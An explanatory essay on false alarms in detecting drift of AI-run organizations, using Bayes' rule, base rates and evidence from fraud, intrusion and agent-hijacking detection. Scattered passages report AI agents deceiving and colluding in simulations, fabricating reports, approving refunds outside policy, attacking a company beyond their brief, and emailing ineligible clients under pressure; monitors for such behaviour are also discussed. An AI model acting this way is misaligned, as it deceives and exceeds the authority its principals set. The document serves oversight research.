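# False positives in detecting drift of AI-run organizations

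## AI-run organizations, drift, and false alarms

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or unit in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions while humans keep the right to direct the organization. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task over many steps with tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. The humans with the right to direct the organization are its principals, such as the owners of a shop, the board of a company or the minister over a government office. Drift is a lasting departure by the organization from what its principals direct it to pursue.

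Proposed signs of drift include fast growth, heavy reinvestment of earnings, decisions that nobody can follow, and a falling number of human vetoes. An efficient organization that does exactly what its owners want produces the same signs. A warning about an organization that has not drifted is a false positive, or false alarm. Anyone who has to decide whether to step in needs to know how often false alarms occur and what overseers can do about them.

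### What exists in late 2026

Few organizations fit the definition so far, and those that do are small. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has bought three digital businesses and runs them on Steve-001, a network of AI agents that it launched on 9 November 2026. The owner sets the goals and permissions. Before an action runs, a policy engine checks it against rules, some set by the owner and some learned by the system. The engine then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let the agents refund customers up to $30 without asking and leave larger refunds to a human.

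During a routine website update in the trial period, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing each other the job of publishing the changes, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to do it. Steve-001 then changed its own working rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Skyfall presents the episode as successful self-improvement and adds that the owner's rules govern every change of this kind. Someone who heard only that a company's agents had rewritten their own working rules might suspect drift.

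The financial results are mixed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue rose 127.7% at one business, that another remained 3% below its level at purchase, and that the third was too new to judge. Skyfall's own announcement is consistent with these figures. It gives the first business's growth as 2.3 times over the last quarter and describes revenue at the second as stabilized after five years of decline. All these figures come from Skyfall, which is the owner, operator and vendor. Skyfall also says that the two older businesses had been on Steve-001 for "over two months", so part of that quarter's growth may predate the agents.

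Andon Labs, a company of about ten people, began by testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It built a simulation called Vending-Bench to test whether a model could run a vending machine business for a simulated year, then put a real machine in the offices of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The agent running it at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A year later, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better.

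Andon then opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. For the shop, the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Both businesses lost money at first because of rent and wages, as Andon acknowledged in the launch post for its Pion system, published in French as *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*. Pion is the platform behind all these ventures, and Andon opened it to a waiting list of outside users in September 2026. The user gives a general direction to one agent, Andonos, which passes tasks to other agents and reports back, and the user can step in at any level. A Russian news item on the launch, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), adds that the businesses running on Pion still lose money. However,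 Andon says in the launch post that the best models were running the vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. The losses from the shop and the café probably exceed that profit.

Andon Labs advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" on its Y Combinator page, *Andon Labs*. But according to Luna's own account in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day on pricing, orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. No outsider has verified that account, but if it is accurate, the shop fits the definition well, since the agent makes the decisions and the humans can still overrule it.

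### Drift and its indicators

An AI-run organization has drifted when there is a lasting departure between what it pursues and what its principals direct. A bad week does not count. Poor results are not necessarily drift either, because an organization can pursue what its principals direct and fail to achieve it. An organization that harms the public because its owners told it to has not drifted. Drift does not have to be intentional. It can come from an agent with aims of its own or from many small adjustments that no agent or human planned.

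An indicator is an observable feature that overseers watch because drift would make it more likely. The term comes from intelligence work, and the most developed attempt to apply it to AI is a framework from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that in theory would signal trouble, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, "agents open bank accounts without permission" is an indicator when it appears on a watch list, and a bank record of such an account is an indication.

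Their list has seven indicators:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the human operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as actions to avoid shutdown
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an objective that nobody intended
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual decay of alignment over successive rounds of deployment

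The last of these is narrower than drift as defined above because it concerns only the model. A firm can depart from its owners' wishes even if none of its models change.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote the list for AI systems, and it does not fully apply to whole organizations. One reason is that a fault can exist in the organization even when each agent acts defensibly. Skyfall's two deadlocked agents, for example, each handed a job to a colleague who seemed better placed to do it. Another reason is that the framework concerns loss of control, in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does, whereas the principals of a drifted organization may still be able to correct it once they notice.

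An overseer also can't directly observe that an action is "covert", "misaligned" or "unauthorized", because these words are already judgments. Most companies exist to acquire resources, so an overseer must know what the principals authorized before calling an acquisition unauthorized. Anyone with access to the books can see growth, reinvestment and veto rates, but these don't show wrongdoing by themselves.

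Few actual cases are on record. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven behaviours have appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. Yet they also write, on the web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true because the behaviours are warning signs of loss of control and can appear without it.

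### The vocabulary of alarms

A flag occurs when an indicator crosses the level overseers have set for it. Flagging can fail in two ways, and a kitchen smoke alarm illustrates both.

Suppose the residents of a large block of flats cook 1,000 dinners in a month, and a fire breaks out at 10 of those dinners. The base rate of fire is then 1%. The alarms sound at 9 of the 10 fires, so their sensitivity is 90%, and the fire they miss is a false negative. They also sound at 99 of the 990 dinners without a fire, when someone is searing a steak. Those 99 alarms are false positives, so the false-positive rate is 99 in 990, or 10%.

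A neighbour who hears an alarm through the wall wants to know what share of alarms mean fire, which is called the precision. Nine of the 108 alarms were caused by fires, so the precision is about 8%. It is easy to confuse this with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless dinners that set off an alarm. The mistake is serious, because 92% of alarms come from harmless dinners even though the false-positive rate is only 10%.

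The likelihood ratio measures how much a single alarm should change the neighbour's belief that there is a fire. The alarm sounds at 90% of fires and 10% of harmless dinners, so it is nine times as likely to sound when there is a fire, giving a ratio of nine. If the ratio were one, the alarm would be useless because it would be equally likely to sound with or without a fire.

The same terms apply to organizations. The base rate is the share of organizations of the kind being monitored that have drifted. Sensitivity is the share of drifted organizations that an indicator flags, the false-positive rate is the share of undrifted organizations that it flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

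A common cause is one fact that produces several signs at once. For example, smoke from a single steak can set off both the alarm over the stove and the one in the corridor, and a neighbour who hears both learns hardly more than a neighbour who hears one. Common causes are a problem for any rule that counts signs, including the rule Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use, which assigns their second-highest warning level when three indicators converge in a single case.

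### Four truths behind a flag

A flagged organization may be efficient and loyal. According to Stanciuc, Skyfall's co-founder Sam Pasupalak announced a plan in July 2026 to buy a small online business and double its revenue within six months. Given that instruction, monthly revenue that more than doubles in a quarter looks like obedience. An overseer who had set the threshold at, say, 50% growth would have flagged a system for doing what its owner had publicly asked for.

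An AI-run organization that seems to have drifted may instead be mistaken or incompetent. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon's own account of how its agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Mona was trying to stock the café, as its principals wanted, but did it badly. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters talked one of Andon's vending agents into giving away its whole inventory. Agents at the start-up HurumoAI fabricated reports, which raises harder questions about concealment. The boundary between error and drift is not sharp, since a single misreading of instructions becomes drift if the organization keeps acting on it for a year.

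The organization may also be following instructions that the observer doesn't know about. Andon Market is a mild example. Its founders told the publication Observer that they opened the shop to learn what an AI manager can and cannot handle, and Petersson has said elsewhere that failures are fine because they are informative. A passer-by who didn't know this might see an almost empty shop spend $100,000 and suppose that the agent had stopped pursuing profit. The instructions behind this experiment are public, but many companies keep theirs secret for ordinary commercial reasons.

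It is also possible that the organization has in fact drifted. Andon's launch post describes the case its founders fear most, in which a misaligned AI runs a company to gather money for its own goals. The closest thing they report comes from a competitive version of Vending-Bench, where several agents try to earn as much as they can. Beginning with Claude Opus 4.6, Andon saw many models collude and behave in deceptive and power-seeking ways. Anthropic changed its training afterwards, and deception fell considerably in Opus 4.8. Even this is ambiguous evidence of drift, because the agents were supposed to make money. Whether collusion departs from the principal's directions depends on what the principal has said, or takes for granted, about how the money should be made.

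In the same post, Andon sorts worrying behaviour into errors that will disappear as models get smarter and "big brain" behaviour that will get worse. This distinction is useful for separating incompetence from more capable behaviour, but it does not help identify the loyal organization or the one under unknown orders. Both may also look more alarming as models improve.

A flag for drift is correct only if the organization has drifted. In the other three situations the flag is a false positive, even if it did some good by leading somebody to a kitchen full of useless eggs. An organization can also be in more than one of these situations at once. For example, it can be incompetent at purchasing and also have drifted in its aims.

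### The parts company

The parts company, an invented firm that resells spare parts, is the worked example from here on. AI agents run it for three human owners, who can veto any proposal the agents put to them.

The company's revenue has doubled each year for two years, from $10 million to $40 million. It reinvests $4 million, about 95%, of its $4.2 million in operating cash flow, the cash that its ordinary business brings in. The owners now veto 1% of proposals, down from 12%. They also periodically sample past decisions and try to reconstruct why the agents made them. They now succeed for 30% of the sample, down from 80%.

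All four signs are present, and each of the four possible explanations fits them. The agents may be very good at selling spare parts, in ways too intricate for the owners to trace, which leaves the owners little to veto. They may be filling warehouses with stock that will never sell. One owner may have told them to expand at any price and forgotten to tell the other two. Or the agents may have come to pursue growth for its own sake, while the owners would rather have had the $4 million. The owners want to know what to conclude from the four figures.

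## How often a flag is right when drift is rare

The owners of the parts company can't draw a conclusion from the four figures alone. They also need to know how common drift is among companies like theirs, and that number isn't in the company's own books. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to combine that number with the four figures.

### Bayes' rule for precision

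Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI-run organizations have drifted, a base rate of 1%. An indicator, say growth above a set level, has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. (Both rates are invented, and finding real ones is a separate problem.) The indicator flags 8 of the 10 drifted organizations and 99 of the 990 others. Of the 107 flags, 8 are right, a precision of 7.5%.

For a base rate b, a sensitivity s and a false-positive rate f, the general formula is:

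precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all organizations that have drifted and receive a flag. The bottom line adds the share that have not drifted and receive one anyway. In the example, that gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099). The same indicator does much better or worse at other base rates:

| Base rate | Drifted organizations in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
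|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

The number of correct flags falls a hundredfold, but the number of false flags barely changes, because in every row at least nine in ten organizations have not drifted.

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The odds of drift after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, or 8 in 107, as before. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against drift. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about tools that predict rare violence, states this as a theorem and notes that at a 1% base rate the ratio must reach 99 before half the flags are right. At a base rate of 10%, a ratio of 9 is enough, and at 0.1% it must be 999.

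Overseers who want better precision should therefore lower the false-positive rate. If the indicator caught all 10 drifted organizations instead of 8, precision would rise only from 7.5% to 9.2%. If it still caught 8 but flagged 1% of innocent organizations instead of 10%, precision would rise to 45%.

### Measurements from fraud and computer security

Nobody has measured the precision of any indicator of drift in AI-run organizations, but researchers have studied the same problem in other fields where wrongdoing is rare and innocent cases look suspicious.

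*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic treatment in computer security. It first uses the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a small computer network that has a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all of those traces but also 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records.

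When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it. But he had assumed the number of intrusions, and he wrote that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they could.

Detecting accounting fraud is more like detecting drift, because the suspect is a whole organization and the evidence comes from its accounts. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compares seven models that predict which companies have misstated their finances. Even the best models flagged more than 100 honest firms for each fraudulent one.

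The value of such a model depended on who used it. All seven cost auditors more than they saved. Investors benefited from using the M-Score, and from a rival, the F-Score, if they set its threshold high. Several models were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations and so can't pursue every false lead. A wrongly suspected firm also loses relatively little market value when a regulator denies a freedom-of-information request. The comparison favours the M-Score, which Beneish himself devised in the late 1990s, so bias is possible.

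Indiana University's Kelley School of Business gives an example of 10,000 listed companies, 60 of them fraudulent. The newer models would catch 42 of the frauds and flag 3,976 honest firms, so about 1% of flags would be right. This is partly because fraud is rare and partly because the models distinguish poorly between fraudulent and honest firms. They flag 70% of frauds and 40% of honest firms, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. Even if one company in ten were fraudulent, only 16% of flags would be right.

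The most recent evidence concerns AI agents, which an attacker can hijack by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that look for hijackings in the record of an agent's actions. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how common hijackings are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how likely an alert is to be right.

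One of their detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At its working threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% are hijacked, its precision falls to 0.004. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share. A detector can do well in such a test and still produce far more false alerts than true ones when attacks are rare.

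Precision depended as much on the kind of innocent case as on the rarity of attacks. Some innocent sessions in the test were "hard negatives", meaning they were difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 12% of the ordinary innocent sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, precision was 0.117 when all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were hard. For drift, an efficient and loyal company that grows fast and needs few vetoes is a hard negative. If the same proportions held, an indicator that overseers tested only on slow-growing companies would seem about three times as precise as it would be on companies like this one.

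Better detectors exist, but their scores can overstate how reliable their flags are. One that read the full text of each session scored 0.999 and flagged no innocent sessions. It had learned the wording of the program that generated the test data, and it did no better than chance on a second data set. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, is more relevant to drift because it asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It ranked sessions in the second data set well (0.930), but with an open model its precision at a 2% attack rate would be about 0.10. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision was 0.32 on that data set and 0.05 on the first. Abbasi and colleagues used one synthetic data set and one set of recorded test runs, and their attackers did not try to evade detection, so the figures may not hold for agents in real companies.

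All these precision figures come from calculation, since the researchers chose the attack rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), counted real alerts instead. They worked with the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

| What lay behind the alert | Share of alerts |
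|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27% |
| Activity with a business justification | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

In the 49%, the rule matched what it was written to match, but the activity was legitimate. Outside firms that the center had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million of the alerts. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the system. In interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 21 security practitioners also attributed most false alarms to legitimate behaviour in their own organizations. A flag on an AI-run company that grows quickly because its owners ordered it to would be the same kind of false alarm.

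The 0.01% describes alerts rather than incidents, and a single break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in that row. If failed attacks also count as hits, at least 27% of the alerts were right. The data come from one research center with an unusually open network, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

### The argument that flags are worthless

Results like these invite a sceptical argument about indicators of drift:

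1. Drift is rare among AI-run organizations.
2. The error rates of indicators are not tiny.
3. Therefore most flags are false.
4. Therefore flags carry no information about drift.

We assume that drift is rare, but nobody has counted how many of the few existing AI-run organizations have drifted. Most companies with human managers probably do roughly what their owners want most of the time, but it isn't clear that the same is true of companies run by agents. Andon Labs saw many models collude and deceive in its competitive simulation, which is some reason for doubt, though a simulated market is not a working company.

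Drift can also accumulate. If 1% of organizations drift each month and no owner notices or corrects it, 11% will have drifted after a year and 30% after three years. At 11%, a flag from the indicator in the worked example is about as likely to be right as wrong. Organizations that run on the same underlying model may also drift together after one update, which could raise the base rate sharply within weeks. None of this shows that drift is common, but a sceptic who relies on a base rate of 1% or 0.1% has to say where the number comes from, as does anyone who relies on 10%.

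**Error rates are not tiny, judging by other fields.** The newer fraud models flag about 40% of honest firms in the Kelley School's example, and the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flags 19% of innocent sessions. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that waiting for many signs at once can still produce many false alarms if any combination of signs counts. Suppose a system watches 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, because the average person matches five by accident.

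Still, 226 in a million is a very low false-positive rate. With a sensitivity of 80% and a base rate of 1%, it would give a precision of 97%. It causes a problem in Pollanen's city because the search there is for a handful of people among a million. His simplifying assumption that the attributes match independently is weak for drift, because efficiency can cause growth, reinvestment and a lack of vetoes together. Waiting for more signs therefore removes fewer false alarms than multiplying their individual false-positive rates suggests.

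Most flags are false when the base rate of drift is 1% and the likelihood ratio is below 99. This follows by arithmetic, but it depends on both numbers being right. With a likelihood ratio of 8, for example, most flags are true once the base rate exceeds one in nine.

Some flags counted as false may also be correct, because researchers usually count a firm as honest if nobody has caught it. Suppose that, for each of the 60 known frauds in the Kelley School's example, two more went unnoticed, and that the models flag those at the same 70% rate. Then 84 of the 3,976 supposedly false flags are correct, and precision triples to about 3%, but most flags are still false.

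A flag is informative even when most flags are false. In the worked example, a flag raises the probability of drift from 1% to 7.5%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2%. An inspector with time for 107 visits would find 8 drifted organizations by visiting the flagged ones and, on average, about one by choosing at random. A flag would be worthless only if its likelihood ratio were exactly one. The newer fraud models come close to this, since their flags raise the probability of fraud only from 0.6% to about 1%.

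A weak flag can also contribute to a stronger case. If another indicator with a likelihood ratio of 8 flagged the same organization, and the two indicators were independent once we know whether it has drifted, the probability of drift would rise from 7.5% to 39%. That independence can't be assumed, for the reason given above.

Overseers can reject the last step without acting on every flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, notes that acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are a small part of the user population, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Whether 7.5% is high enough to justify an inspection, or anything more drastic, depends on the cost of inspections and the harm from missed cases.

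The sceptic has a good point about accusations. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are more than 12 to 1 that a flagged company hasn't drifted, but a person who hears that it has "tripped an indicator of drift" may well think that it probably has.

### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is the rate in some group, which statisticians call a reference class. Any organization belongs to many reference classes. The parts company, for example, is an AI-run organization, an AI-run reseller, a company with three owners, and a company whose agents can spend money without asking. The rate of drift may differ in each class.

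Go back to the 1,000 organizations with 10 cases of drift. Suppose that in 100 of them the agents can spend without approval, and that 6 of the 10 cases are among those 100. The indicator performs equally well everywhere. The same flag now means three different things:

| Reference class | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 organizations | 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
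| The 100 whose agents spend freely | 6% | 4.8 | 9.4 | 34% |
| The other 900 | 0.4% | 3.2 | 89.6 | 3.4% |

All three rows are correct. For an organization whose agents spend freely, 34% is the better estimate because it accounts for that spending, which the 7.5% leaves out.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) recommends that regulators do this kind of narrowing for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Bets in which inside information could matter make up 11.3% of the population studied. If flagged trades concentrate in that category, a flag there is more likely to reflect inside knowledge than the pooled figure suggests. In the extreme case where all insider trading falls in that category, the base rate there is nearly nine times the overall one.

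Limiting a weak indicator to high-risk cases doesn't always make it worth using. In the 2021 working paper, Beneish and Vorst report that most of the seven fraud models are worth their cost to investors only among firms with an extreme risk of misreporting, and that none is worth its cost to auditors even among those firms.

Narrowing the class can also change the error rates. Companies whose agents spend freely may grow faster for innocent reasons and so be flagged more often, just as the hard negatives were more likely to set off the hijacking detector. If the indicator flagged 30% of the innocent companies in that group instead of 10%, precision there would drop from 34% to about 15%. That is still twice the precision for the whole population, but much of the gain from narrowing the class would be lost.

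An overseer can also easily count the same evidence twice. For example, the overseer might put the parts company in the class "AI-run firms that double their revenue every year" and use that class's higher base rate. The growth flag then adds no information, because every firm in the class has one. The overseer should define the class by facts other than the flag, preferably ones written down before looking. Each added detail also shrinks the class. There may be only one AI-run parts reseller with three owners and $40 million in revenue, which is too few for a useful base rate.

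The owners of the parts company could reasonably defend a base rate of 1% or 10%. With the invented error rates, the probability of drift given the growth flag alone is then 7.5% or 47%. Measuring the company's growth more precisely would not narrow that gap.

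## Setting error rates without a confirmed case of drift

A count of confirmed cases would narrow that gap, but there seem to be none. Searches of news reports and research papers up to 4 December 2026 found no AI-run organization confirmed to have drifted as a whole. The searches did not cover AI incident databases, and a company that found drift in its own operations might not disclose it.

A few cases come close to confirmed drift in an AI-run organization. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report that relays CNBC, says IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds outside company policy because customers rewarded it with good reviews, but this was one agent doing one job. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that the founder of HurumoAI estimated that 10% of what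 his agents told him was made up, but the agents did produce the app he wanted. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* recounts that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 although they knew this was outside their brief, but they were taking a test and not running an organization.

Of the three rates in the formula for precision, only the sensitivity strictly requires organizations that have drifted.

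### The false-positive rate

To estimate the false-positive rate, overseers can run the indicator on organizations that auditors have examined closely and judged loyal, then count the flags. If it flags 14 of 200, the estimate is 7%. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in which 200 they picked, runs from about 4% to 11%. With a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, precision then lies between about 7% and 17%.

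Auditors will sometimes miss drift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, for example, how agents that work together can gradually shift their shared reading of a task away from what the principal meant, while each agent checks its work only against the information it already has. Every step can look reasonable, so an auditor who samples decisions may find nothing wrong.

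Suppose that 4 of the 200 organizations have drifted without the auditors noticing, and that the indicator flags 80% of such cases. About 3 of the 14 flags are then correct, and the true false-positive rate is about 11 in 196, or 5.6%, so the apparent rate of 7% makes the indicator look worse than it is. If the indicator misses the same cases as the auditors, all 14 flags are false and the rate stays at about 7%, but nobody learns that the indicator missed those cases.

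The choice of organizations can cause a larger error in the opposite direction. Auditors may hesitate to certify a company that grows very fast or whose decisions they can't follow. The 200 certified companies will then include few hard negatives, and the estimated false positive rate will be too low. Auditors should judge loyalty on evidence other than the indicator they are testing and include fast growers on purpose.

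Simulations can supply loyal organizations while real ones are scarce. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, where an agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In ten runs without any pressure, the agent searched only for eligible clients. But the firm couldn't prove that one to five recipients per run, about 10% of the total, were eligible, because duplicate records contradicted each other. An indicator that counted improper emails would have flagged a loyal agent for the firm's poor records. Voroshilov therefore sorted every breach by cause (faulty data, careless execution or a widened scope) and counted only widened scope as drift.

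### An upper limit on the base rate

If auditors check n organizations and find no drift, the base rate p may still be above zero. The chance that n independent organizations are all free of drift is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest base rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

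Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this rule for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their own series of operations.

The limit is looser when audits miss cases. If an audit catches a drifted organization with probability d, the chance that any one audit reveals drift is d × p, and the limit becomes 3/(d × n). Audits that catch only half the cases therefore double it:

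| Organizations audited, none found to have drifted | Limit if audits catch every case | Limit if audits catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

(These are exact values. The shortcut 3/n would give 30% in the first row.)

The first row is closest to the present situation. Skyfall and Andon Labs run a handful of businesses between them, and even if a perfect audit of ten such businesses found no drift, the base rate could still be one in four. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore hardly evidence that drift is rare. If audits catch half the cases, the owners of the parts company would need clean results from about 60 comparable companies to rule out a base rate of 10%.

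They would also need those companies to drift independently. If 200 companies ran on four models and drift came from the model, the audits would count as closer to four independent observations than 200. A clean result for businesses that agents have run for only a few months, like Skyfall's, is also weak evidence about companies in their third year.

Treating an upper limit as a best guess makes an estimate too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities taken from the rule. If two independent limits each have a 5% chance of being too low, both are too low only 0.25% of the time, so a calculation that uses both is far more pessimistic than its "95%" label suggests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly criticizes decisions based on upper limits and concludes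 that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which in practice means stating a full range of plausible rates and how likely each one is.

### Built cases for measuring sensitivity

Researchers can measure an indicator's sensitivity by setting up simulated companies, making them drift from their directions, and counting how often the indicator flags them. No such test seems to have been published for whole organizations, but two experiments have produced material that could be used in one.

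Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on the same 12 tasks. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote up the result. Each scenario resembled a real case in which a US federal agency acted against wrongdoing. In one, a bank wanted 25% more profit from lending and observed that its best customers were often poor or minority households that refinanced and paid late fees. In the other two tasks, coding agents built software. One program was a news recommender, in which false articles tended to attract more views. The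 other decided which patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Language models graded the proposals for business value and adherence to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic specifies how its models should behave. Shen and colleagues measured the software's outcomes directly, such as the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

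With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on adherence than single agents, averaged over all the tasks. In the consultancy, single agents led on adherence by 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored very high, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals.

Crowdworkers who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them found the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with the model graders' averages of 0.85 and 0.42. Human and model scores correlated moderately, at 0.57. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between human raters is unknown.

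Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the teams divided and coordinated their work. An agent that only has to produce a financial projection doesn't weigh the whole plan, and a constraint that nobody writes into the sub-task tends to be overlooked. Some agents objected by email, but their teammates ignored the objections and then left those agents out of later emails.

The gap also depends on the model. It was similarly large with Sonnet 4. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task but remained in the news recommender. The two GPT models showed no gap overall.

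These teams departed from a developer's specification while serving a client's goal, so they had not drifted from their principals. When the bank asked how to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, the team told it how, while a single agent refused and proposed an ethical alternative. The single agent therefore departed further from the client's request than the team did.

The news recommender is a partial exception, because its brief capped misinformation at 5% of recommended articles. In one pair of runs, the single agent's system reached 20% and the team's reached 88%. One agent on the team documented the goal of minimizing misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. The team broke an instruction, but one faulty program is closer to an error than to a lasting change in what an organization pursues.

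Shen and colleagues also assembled 90 consultancies with varying shares of agents ordered to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered adherence to ethics, but they didn't raise business scores in proportion. An indicator that relied on unusual business success would probably have missed those consultancies.

Voroshilov's simulation more closely resembles drift from principals, though it has only one agent and covers a single working day. A manager sent the agent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, although only 14 of 415 contacts were eligible. None of the messages lifted a restriction. When the agent's instructions said only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, it wrote to ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. When the instructions specified who was eligible, it did so in 4 of 15 runs according to the results table, or 2 of 15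 according to the abstract.

In all 15 runs with full instructions, the agent searched at least once for contacts beyond the eligible group. An indicator based on searches would have flagged every run, while one based on sent emails would have flagged two or four. If a wider search counts as drift, the email indicator would have missed the other runs; otherwise, those runs were harmless exploration. The researcher has to decide whether a wider search counts as drift before calculating sensitivity.

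### How far built cases carry over

Sensitivity measured on constructed cases probably overstates how well a detector would catch real drift. Researchers design their tasks so that the goals conflict sharply, and the agents in these two experiments had no particular reason to hide anything from a monitor. A detector can also learn patterns specific to the simulation instead of signs of wrongdoing, as the near-perfect detector in Abbasi and colleagues' tests did. However, real drift could be easier to detect in one respect, because it may last for months and leave many more traces than a one-day run.

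The results may also go out of date or not apply to another company. The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 removed most of the gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, so a sensitivity measured with one model may not hold for the next. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent relaxed the rule on investor status with one set of records and the rule on consent with another. An indicator based only on missing consent would have worked at just one of the two firms, even though both used the same agent.

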